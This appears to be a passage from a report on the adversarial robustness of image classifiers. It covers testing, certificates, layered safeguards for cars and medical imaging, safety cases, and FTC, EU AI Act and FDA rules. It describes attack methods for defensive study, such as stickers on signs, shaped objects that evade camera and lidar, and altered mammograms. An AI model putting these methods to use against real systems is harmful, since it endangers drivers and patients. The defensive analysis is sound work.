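Xie and colleagues attacked their own system in the last of these ways, searching for inputs that would both cause a wrong answer and mislead the component that predicts the type of attack. That component was wrong more often as the search gave more weight to misleading it.

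Adversarial training has held up much better than these other defences. Additional attacks on the leaderboard entries described earlier lowered their robust accuracy by about 2 to 11 points. A drop of a few points hardly matters if the model was already far from secure. For example, lowering robust accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1% raises the chance of at least one failure in ten inputs from 94% to 96%. A similar drop matters much more for a model that seemed almost perfect. If testers measure 99.9% but the true figure is 97.9%, the chance is 19% instead of 1%.

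#### Better evaluation

Researchers responded to the broken defences by standardizing their tests. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard and noted that AutoAttack had found lower robust accuracy than the original publications in almost every case. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, such leaderboards also excluded defences that are hard to evaluate, for example because they use randomness. Excluding them makes the published scores more trustworthy, but a developer who uses an excluded defence can't rely on those scores.

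A standard set of attacks is only a starting point for testing robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that researchers often measure robustness improperly, and recommends a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Testers should design adaptive attacks, use several different kinds, and check that each search ran until it stopped improving. AutoAttack partly automates the last two steps, but it isn't tailored to any particular new defence.

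Many defences never face an adaptive attack, partly because designing one takes expert time. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They gave the agents a description of each defence and its code, and asked for a program that produces adversarial examples. On 24 simplified defences written as teaching exercises, one agent succeeded 75% of the time. On 51 implementations from real research, the same agent succeeded 13% of the time and the best agent 21%. These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. If so, attackers will need less expertise, but developers will also be able to test their own defences with less effort.

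The researchers selected 211 papers that described a defence and came with code, but they could get the code from only 46 of them to run. They blame outdated software and missing instructions rather than errors in the papers. Still, if outsiders can't run a defence, they have to rely on its developers' own figures for robust accuracy.

Claims to have broken a defence also need checking. One team reported that an adaptive attack had reduced accuracy almost to zero for a multi-resolution defence, which combines views of an image at several levels of detail. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that some of the perturbations were as large as 160/255, or 20 times the permitted size. Attacks within the limit still reduced accuracy, but by considerably less than the team had reported. Many of the images that the defence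 misclassified also looked like the wrong class to people, so they may not have been true adversarial examples.

### What certificates leave out

A certificate rules out better attacks, but only within its perturbation budget, which is usually small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the radii certified by randomized smoothing are typically so small that a change can exceed them and still be invisible to people.

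In the earlier example, the certified ℓ2 radius was only 0.95 even when the classifier gave the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size 0.95 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.6 of a brightness step. A sticker that covers 5% of the photograph and changes the values there by half their range has an ℓ2 size of about 43, or 46 times the certified radius. Four times as much noise could raise the maximum radius to 3.8, which is still far below 43, and would make the photograph much harder to classify.

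PatchCleanser, the masking method tested on traffic signs, can prove robustness to small stickers but not to slight changes across the whole image. A developer therefore has to choose which attacks to certify against, just as with adversarial training.

A certificate from randomized smoothing also has a small chance of being wrong, because it is estimated from random noise samples. At 99.9% confidence, an operator who certifies a million inputs should expect up to 1,000 incorrect certificates. An incorrect certificate overstates the true radius, but it doesn't mean that an attack has succeeded. An attacker also can't easily predict which certificates will be wrong, since the operator draws new noise each time.

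Faster methods can add conditions. Park and colleagues set the safety margin for their faster network using a separate collection of images. The guarantee holds only if those images come from the same source as the ones the system will later receive. A new camera could break that condition, and so could an attacker, because altered images are not a random sample from the usual source. The proof shows that the slow, smoothed classifier gives a constant answer around an ordinary image, but not that the fast network will give the same answer once someone has altered that image.

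Certificates also don't stop an attacker from choosing which inputs to attack. If a model has a certificate for 60% of inputs, an attacker who can choose will look for weaknesses among the other 40%.

### Changes after testing

A robustness test result applies to one version of a model and one source of data. Li and colleagues kept the attack the same but changed the data, using other collections of similar photographs and 15 kinds of artificial defect, such as fog, blur and noise. Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 changes, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some conditions caused much larger drops, such as fog (30 points) and changed contrast (32 points) for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models.

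An operator who monitors only clean accuracy could miss much of a decline in robustness. On the changed data, the top model's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, a loss of less than a fifth, while its robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a loss of more than a third.

Averages over many models can also mislead. Gaussian noise typically reduced robust accuracy by 9 points, but it reduced one model's by 46. That model ranked 22nd on the ordinary test and 57th when Li and colleagues included changed data and unfamiliar attacks.

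Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most robustness when the data or attacks change. Across changed data and unfamiliar attacks together, the top model in their comparison lost about 31 points of robust accuracy, and the lowest-ranked model listed lost 18. Both lost slightly over 40% of their original robust accuracy, and the top model remained well ahead, at 40% against 25%. A high score on the ordinary robustness test is still worth having, but it poorly predicts robustness in use. The researchers predict that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on ImageNet under these changes in the data.

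Developers also change the model itself. A hospital might fine-tune a robust classifier by training it further on the hospital's own scans. If this training uses only ordinary images, the network may learn fragile patterns again. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats this as a trade-off for developers to measure. Compression raises a similar problem. To fit a model into a phone or a car, a developer may store its parameters less precisely or remove some of them. This changes the function the model computes, so a robustness score measured before compression may no longer apply.

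*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating robust models as new attacks appear, which is sensible because most defences still focus on small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. But the conflict Xie and colleagues found between pixel and colour changes suggests that training against a new attack could weaken protection against an old one. A developer would therefore have to repeat the earlier tests after each update.

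### The case for partial robustness

Like locks and passwords, a partly robust classifier won't stop every attacker, but it can be worth having if it makes attacks expensive or risky enough that most people give up. In the experiment with traffic signs, an attacker who altered real signs needed about two attempts on average to fool the undefended network and about 40 to fool the defended one. That is a large difference if each attempt means printing a sign and mounting it beside a road.

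Partial robustness also stops the easiest attacks. Someone without much expertise might download a published adversarial patch or build an attack on a freely available model. Such transfer attacks already fail fairly often. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports that attacks on systems that compare satellite images became much weaker when researchers built them on one kind of network and used them on another. In the tests on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack and target never worked. A defence that stops most of the transfer attacks that still work would leave only attackers with the skill and patience to study the target system.

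A low average attack success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can test many attacks in private and use only the best one. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested their altered traffic signs on a second, undefended network, only 7.14% of the digital attacks worked. They then printed signs that had done well in simulation and drove past them with a camera. The second network misread the best altered sign in 96.68% of the frames in which it detected a sign.

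The value of deterrence therefore depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, each failure leads to the attacker being caught with probability c, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. If attempts are independent,

chance of succeeding before being caught = s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures lead to capture | 20% of failures lead to capture | Every failure leads to capture |
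|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no defence) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 97% | 63% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 72% | 11% | 2.5% |

A classifier that stops three quarters of attacks makes little difference if attackers can fail and try again with almost no consequences. If every failure led to an arrest, the same classifier would stop most attackers. Reducing the success rate from 25% to 2.5% helps much more, but an attacker who is rarely caught will probably still succeed eventually.

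There seem to be no good measurements of how much money and effort adversarial attacks take in practice, so an operator has to judge from the circumstances whether partial robustness is enough. It is most likely to be enough when an attacker can't practise in private, has to work with a particular input, and gains little from a single success. A staffed entrance with face recognition comes close to meeting these conditions. An impostor has to turn up in person with a mask that resembles one specific employee, and a guard will notice a second or third failure.

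Malware developers can test thousands of versions offline at almost no risk, then send one that succeeds to millions of computers. A detector that stops 75% of disguised files therefore mainly adds to their preparation time. A monotonic classifier is more useful because its guarantee against added content holds no matter how many versions they try.

Many systems fall between these cases. A clinic that alters scans to defraud an insurer has to put its name on every claim, so investigators could trace a pattern of suspicious scans back to it. But the clinic can choose among thousands of patients, and a failed attempt may look like an ordinary healthy scan. Partial robustness would deter the clinic only if the insurer could tell that a correctly classified scan had been altered. A sticker on a road sign is harder to trace, and the attacker can practise on a car of the same model, so a carmaker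 has less reason than the insurer to count on deterrence.

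## What can other safeguards add?

A system with a partly robust classifier can still be acceptable if other safeguards stop enough of the attacks that get past the classifier. For example, a bank can tolerate a weaker face classifier if an employee confirms every large transfer. But a second check adds little if the same attack defeats both checks.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed. If both miss the same attacks, 10% succeed and the second check is useless. Between these extremes,

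chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each check and r is the correlation between their failures. With r = 0.1, 1.9% of attacks succeed, so even a slight overlap nearly doubles the attacker's chances. With r = 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. An operator can't work out r by testing each check separately, and has to try the same attacks on both.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

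Self-driving cars usually combine several kinds of sensor, an approach called sensor fusion. A sticker that fools a camera barely affects lidar, because it changes an object's colour but not its shape. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes random attacks, which extra sensors help withstand, from deliberate attacks by someone who knows the sensor, against which extra sensors don't help.

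How the car combines its sensors also matters. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of two sensors. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker has a 1% chance of hiding a real obstacle and a 19% chance of creating a false one. If it brakes only when both detect one, these chances are reversed.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that one object could go undetected by both sensors. They changed the shape of a traffic cone, which alters the camera image and the lidar reading together, until the software missed it in both. In a simulator, a car running the open-source Apollo driving system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The researchers also 3D-printed their objects. A lidar mounted on a real car failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature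 test both sensors missed the object at 85–90% of positions.

The attackers in this study knew exactly how the software combined its sensor data, but that knowledge wasn't essential, since objects designed for one fusion method fooled other methods about 75% of the time.

An attacker may not need to fool both the camera and the lidar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack on lidar alone that worked on all eight detectors tested, including some that also used a camera. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so false lidar points in line with a real car can still match the camera image.

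*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Strong vertical blur in the camera image lowered one system's detection score by 25% and multiplied another's average distance error by five. Deleting 70% of the radar points changed the same two measures by less than 3%.

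The researchers say this happens because these systems rely mainly on the camera. Such detectors commonly find possible objects in the image first, then refine these detections using only the radar points that match. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software may discard the radar points that could have revealed the mistake. The tests applied general distortions to recorded data, so an attack tailored to each system could do more damage. A car could also detect such heavy blur and stop relying on the camera, but the tests didn't cover this.

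Attacks on fusion remain poorly understood. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only a few examined fusion and real-world tests were limited. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports that sending matching false signals to the camera and lidar worked 85.5% of the time in 400 recorded scenes. But that figure is for PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues list as a lidar detector, so it may not apply to software that compares data from both sensors.

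Extra sensors make attacks harder. *Navigating Threats* (2024) notes that attackers often need separate tools for the camera and the lidar, such as stickers and lasers, which makes attacks more expensive and complex. Cao and colleagues add that the attacker must synchronize these tools precisely.

### Can doctors spot altered images?

Human review is the most common safeguard in medicine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used an image generator to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from others. The altered versions fooled diagnostic software on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them on 209 of 319.

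Five breast radiologists then judged whether images, half of them altered, were real. After a training session with pairs of real and altered mammograms, they repeated the test on new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before training | Altered images spotted, after training | Real images accepted, before training | Real images accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
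| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved after training. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images but also rejected more real ones.

Even the best result would be hard to use in practice. Suppose 10 of 100,000 mammograms are altered. A radiologist who spots 71% of altered images and accepts 94% of real ones would find about seven of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 6,000 real mammograms.

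The radiologists didn't have to make a diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. It also concerns a threat that robust training can't address. Once someone has erased a tumour from an image, both a perfectly robust classifier and a radiologist should call that image healthy.

When an attack makes only small pixel changes, the radiologist may not see them, but the tumour is still visible, so the software's "healthy" result looks wrong. The researchers suggest that experts may therefore catch such attacks more easily.

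Newer evidence also suggests that people often miss fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them made entirely by AI. Only 41% noticed AI-generated images before learning what the study was about. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and experience made no difference to their accuracy.

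### Deferring to the software

A reviewer can correct the software's errors only by disagreeing with it. In an experiment reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of real products, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

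Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans. When software falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as clear, compared with 63.3% without the software. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as clear with or without the software. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

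An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which ten breast-screening readers examined cancers that AI had missed. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The human check was therefore much weaker in the cases where it was needed. The study was small, and the AI's mistakes were ordinary errors rather than the result of attacks.

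Training may not stop people from accepting wrong advice from software. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, also describes the opposite problem, in which people reject the software's advice when they shouldn't.

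A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. This makes the two checks more independent, but loses much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day, ten of them altered. Its robust model would misclassify 6.4% of the unaltered images and a quarter of the altered ones. The operator sets the threshold so that the model refers 80% of the images it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right.

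People then have to review about 14,500 images a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 120 hours. If the reviewers are always right, they prevent about 5,100 ordinary errors and two errors under attack. Abstention can therefore be worthwhile because it prevents ordinary errors, even if it stops few attacks.

Abstention works better with robust models than with standard ones, whose confidence scores under attack are often too high to trigger it. But an adaptive attack can search for an error that also exceeds the confidence threshold. An attacker could even try to cause abstentions, filling the review queue until staff start to rush. In a moving car, there may be no time for human review, so the software needs a safe default such as slowing down.

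### Authenticating images and sensor data

Authentication checks whether data has changed since a trusted device recorded it. RSNA recommends attaching a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, when a scanner captures an image. The scanner computes a short code from the whole image and signs it with a secret key. The hospital's software later recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key.

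A digital signature check fails if someone has changed even a single pixel by one brightness step. It also detects larger changes, such as an erased tumour, whereas a robust classifier is designed to resist only changes within a set perturbation budget. RSNA also suggests invisible watermarks that carry identity data, but the press release doesn't report a test of either measure.

Signatures don't help if the attacker acts before the device records the data. If someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign, the camera will still give its picture a valid signature, and a lidar will sign false readings caused by an attacker's laser. A dishonest clinic could sign its own altered scans if it controls the key. Compressing or resizing an image also breaks the signature, so the software has to check the original first. Older scans have no signature, and a hospital can't reject them all.

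Forensic software can look for traces of editing in unsigned images. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a collection of 8,577 lung CT images in which researchers had added or removed nodules. Detectors trained on these images could find the altered areas, and kept some of this ability on images that differed from their training data. But a forensic detector is also a classifier, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

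### Limiting queries and monitoring results

Query limits make it harder to develop an attack by trial and error. If an attack takes 10,000 queries and each account can make 100 a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to create. Query limits do nothing against transfer attacks, which are developed on another model, or against someone who can test a copy of the product offline, as malware developers do.

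Monitoring addresses failures that the other safeguards miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how hundreds of US hospitals used software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the software. An analysis of 38,455 hospital stays found that the software missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall error rate.

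But monitoring can miss small attacks. If a screening programme misses 117 of 600 cancers a year, that number would vary by up to about 20 through chance alone, so ten extra misses caused by an attacker wouldn't stand out. Some results also arrive late, because doctors may not find a missed cancer for a year or two.

When monitoring reveals a problem, the operator needs to be able to withdraw or update the model quickly. Withdrawing it requires someone with the authority to switch it off, and an earlier version or enough staff to replace it. AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the MASAI breast-screening trial, so withdrawing it would raise that workload by almost 80%.

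Staff may also be out of practice. In four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after, and a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

### Redesigning traffic signs

Designers can sometimes change what the classifier has to recognize, as with the redesigned traffic signs mentioned earlier. For each of seven signs, Shua and colleagues collected five alternative symbols, trained a model with each, and kept the symbol that gave the highest robust accuracy. They then adjusted the symbols' colours in small steps while training the model, and these colour changes produced most of the improvement.

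| | Original signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training against pixel changes | 87.84% | 93.47% |
| Robust accuracy, pixel changes | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| Clean accuracy, training against stickers | 95.81% | 97.11% |
| Robust accuracy, stickers | 67.53% | 83.86% |

The sticker results matter more on a road. The redesigned signs cut the success rate of sticker attacks from about 32% to 16%. Unlike robust training, they also raised clean accuracy.

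In an online test, 108 people recognized an average of 94% of the original signs, 93% of those designed to resist stickers and 90% of those designed to resist pixel changes. They saw a guide to the signs first and didn't have to recognize them while driving. The classifier tests used artificial images, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain on a real road.

A carmaker can update a classifier in software and reverse the update if it causes problems. New road signs could benefit every manufacturer, but a country would need years to replace the old ones. Cars would have to read both designs in the meantime, which the study didn't test. If a new kind of attack required different symbols, the country might have to replace the signs again. Redesign isn't an option for tumours or malware, and it makes most sense when one authority controls the objects and replaces them regularly,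 as with number plates.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to cover residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. For attacks, a basic estimate is

successful attacks = attempts × chance that the classifier fails × chance that the other safeguards then fail

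The last factor must reflect how well the other safeguards work after the classifier has failed. Suppose attackers alter 100 scans a year to make the classifier miss a visible cancer, and it misses 25. If doctors also missed 29% of those cancers, as readers did without AI in the eye-tracking experiment, about seven attacks would succeed. If they missed 61%, as readers did with AI, about 15 would. A developer who tested the doctors without the software would underestimate the risk by about half.

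Testing safeguards together takes more work than testing them separately. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 10% of attacks, testers need about 30 independent attempts without a miss. Multiplying the results for two checks to get 1% is valid only if their failures are independent. Showing directly that fewer than 1% of attacks get past both takes about 300 attempts against the two checks at once, including attacks designed to defeat both.

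The number of attack attempts is usually unknown, so the safety case should give results for a plausible range and compare the harm in each case with a limit set before testing. If the system is acceptable only when attacks are rare, the developer needs evidence that they will stay rare, or must restrict how people use the system. The case should also show that reviewers can handle the expected workload, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. It should state which events would invalidate the harm estimate, such as the theft of a signing key, and whether the system must stop operating when one occurs.

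## What do regulators require developers to disclose?

In the United States, a company that claims its classifier resists attack must have evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, applied this rule to IntelliVision, whose face recognition software controls access to home security systems and smart-home panels. From late 2018, IntelliVision's website claimed that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

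In its *Complaint*, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision's tests were insufficient to support an unqualified claim, and that the company hadn't tested how well the technology worked for different demographic groups. The agency didn't describe anyone fooling the software. It didn't have to prove that a photo could do so, because it also treats an important claim as deceptive if it's made without adequate evidence.

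It is hard to see what evidence would have been adequate. Even thousands of failed attempts with photographs would show only that such attempts rarely succeed with the kinds of photograph tested.

The FTC also challenged claims unrelated to attacks. IntelliVision told customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market, but on one measure it did not rank among the top 100 algorithms NIST had tested. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, the company used images of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those images.

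IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC received no public comments on the proposed order and voted 5–0 to approve the final version. It announced the decision in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims*, 2025). The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

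### Testing before making a claim

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its face recognition is, how its performance differs by gender, ethnicity or skin tone, and how well it detects spoofing. It also forbids any claim about detecting spoofing unless the company already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim.

Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results, where the images came from, how many images and people the tests covered, and how testers altered the images, for example to change the lighting. It must also record anything that contradicts the results.

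The order doesn't set a minimum detection rate or specify a standard test. If competent testers found that the software rejected 80% of masks, IntelliVision could advertise that figure, as long as the advertisement wasn't otherwise misleading. The company must keep its test records and give them to the FTC on request, but it doesn't have to publish them, so a buyer may see only the advertised result.

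Vague claims can also create problems. IntelliVision claimed "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias. In a statement explaining his vote, published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, argued that the company therefore needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of the phrase.

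The same reasoning could apply to "robust". If a reasonable buyer would take the word to cover stickers and masks, a developer that had tested only tiny pixel changes might need evidence about those too. But Ferguson was writing about bias, and the FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case over an undefined claim of robustness.

### Missed weapons and false alarms

The FTC brought a similar case against Evolv, which sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners use electromagnetic fields to measure the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and Evolv advertised that it used AI to tell weapons from harmless items. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal belongings.

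In October 2022, a scanner at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. According to NBC Chicago, the district's data showed that the scanners had detected five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over items such as laptops.

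A disclosed error rate is of little use to a buyer unless the developer defines it. The FTC didn't explain in its announcement what the 50% measures. If it is the share of harmless visitors whom the scanner stops, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. If it is the share of alarms that are false, the school could have far fewer students to search.

The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items or false alarm rates. The evidence must be sufficient when weighed with all other relevant and reliable evidence, so Evolv can't rely on one favourable test and ignore the rest. The settlement also gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. Like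 IntelliVision, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Part of the FTC's case against Evolv concerned an outside test that the company had advertised as fully independent. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report. A developer could mislead buyers in the same way by choosing the attacks for an "independent" evaluation of its robust classifier.

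Both orders bind only the companies named in them, though the general ban on deceptive claims applies much more widely. The orders cover what a company claims, and neither requires it to publish its robust accuracy or attack success rate. A developer who makes no claims about attacks may therefore have little to disclose under these rules.

### Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring some developers to describe their systems' limits even if they make no advertising claims. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions for use to the organization that will operate the system. Among other things, these must cover:

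- the system's intended purpose;
- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that the operator can expect, including the measures used for accuracy;
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels;
- how people should oversee the system, and what maintenance it needs.

These instructions go to the operator. A hospital would receive them, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to give them to patients.

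Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. A developer who retrains or compresses a model would therefore need to check that it still resists attack.

In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, "robustness" mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Researchers on adversarial examples use the word to mean resistance to those attacks. A developer could therefore report good robustness in the legal sense after testing only blur and sensor noise, but would still have to address attacks separately.

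Article 15 requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, which it calls "adversarial examples". Adversarial training is one possible measure. Signing images when a scanner records them, or sending suspicious cases to a person, might also count.

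Article 15 may not cover attackers who are allowed to use the system. It requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", but a clinic that alters its own scans to defraud an insurer is an authorized user. The article's sentence on adversarial examples doesn't specify who the attacker is, so a court could still read it as covering the clinic.

Companies that break these rules can be fined under the Act up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small firms.

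#### Which systems the articles cover

Many of the systems discussed so far fall outside Articles 13 and 15. The table uses the 2024 Act's categories and the postponed dates in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026.

| System | Do Articles 13 and 15 apply directly? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
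| Face recognition that identifies people remotely, without their active involvement | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Face recognition that only confirms a claimed identity | No | None |
| Cars and airport security equipment | No | None |
| Ordinary antivirus software | No | None |

Most diagnostic software needs outside certification under the EU's rules for medical devices, so Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act should apply to it. That may change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the Act treat medical devices more like cars. The medical device rules require manufacturers to specify the IT security measures needed to run their software safely, but they don't mention adversarial examples.

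The exception for confirming identity covers some systems that people may try to fool with presentation attacks, such as wearing a mask. A system that compares a customer's face with the photo on their bank account checks only whether the person is who they claim to be, so it isn't high-risk on that basis, though the bank may still have duties under other laws. A system that picks faces out of a crowd is high-risk, and someone may try to fool it with a mask too.

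For cars and airport scanners, the Act requires the Commission to take Articles 13 and 15 into account when it writes future rules for those products. Until then, carmakers follow the vehicle rules described earlier, which set no minimum robust accuracy.

### FDA guidance on AI threats

In the United States, developers of medical AI also have to satisfy the FDA. The agency's most detailed advice on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued on January 7, 2025. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they ask to sell a device that uses AI. The draft isn't binding on manufacturers or the FDA, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

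The draft lists threats that particularly affect AI, which the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) summarizes:

- data poisoning, in which someone adds false or altered data;
- model inversion and theft, which reveal details of a model or copy it;
- model evasion, which uses inputs made to deceive the model;
- data leakage;
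- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data;
- bias introduced by manipulating the training data or in other ways;
- performance drift caused by manipulating the data the model receives.

Model evasion is another name for an attack with adversarial examples. Model theft can make evasion easier because the attacker can practise on the stolen copy in private. A manufacturer that tests evasion only through the public interface would therefore underestimate such an attacker.

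The draft also covers labeling, which includes the instructions and other information supplied with a device. It recommends telling users that the device relies on AI, what the model's inputs and outputs are, how well it performs and what its known limitations are. An appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of such facts in a standard layout. Vulnerability to adversarial examples could reasonably count as a known limitation, but the manufacturer would have to decide how to describe it.

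The FDA doesn't seem to have finalized the draft. Its medical device centre's list of planned guidance, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, puts the final version on the "B-list", which has lower priority than the "A-list". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on AI is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which may refer to the same document.

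#### Binding duties for connected devices

Some cybersecurity duties are already law under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), they apply to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. They must also give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.

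It is less clear whether these duties cover adversarial examples. A conventional cyberattack might exploit a programming error that the manufacturer can correct, but an adversarial example can work even if the code works as intended, and there may be no update available that removes the weakness. The draft guidance treats evasion as a cybersecurity threat, which suggests that manufacturers should consider it. But the legal duties that the Congressional Research Service describes don't include testing against adversarial examples.

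The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), recommends how to meet these duties and covers design, labeling and the documents manufacturers should submit. It replaced a June 2025 version. The guidance is final in the sense that the FDA has finished it, but its recommendations aren't binding.

*FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), written by lawyers for Bloomberg Government, notes that the FDA's guidance requires no specific technical measures. The guidance recommends that manufacturers describe possible attacks and countermeasures, assess the remaining risk, and tell users enough about the device's protections and risks to respond to them. This advice would suit a robust classifier. For example, a hospital that knows a model resists only small pixel changes could restrict who may upload images.

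The usual route to the US market for medical AI devices may do little to make manufacturers measure robust accuracy. By June 2026, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them because it found them substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If nobody tested the earlier device against adversarial examples, there is no robust accuracy figure for the new device to match.

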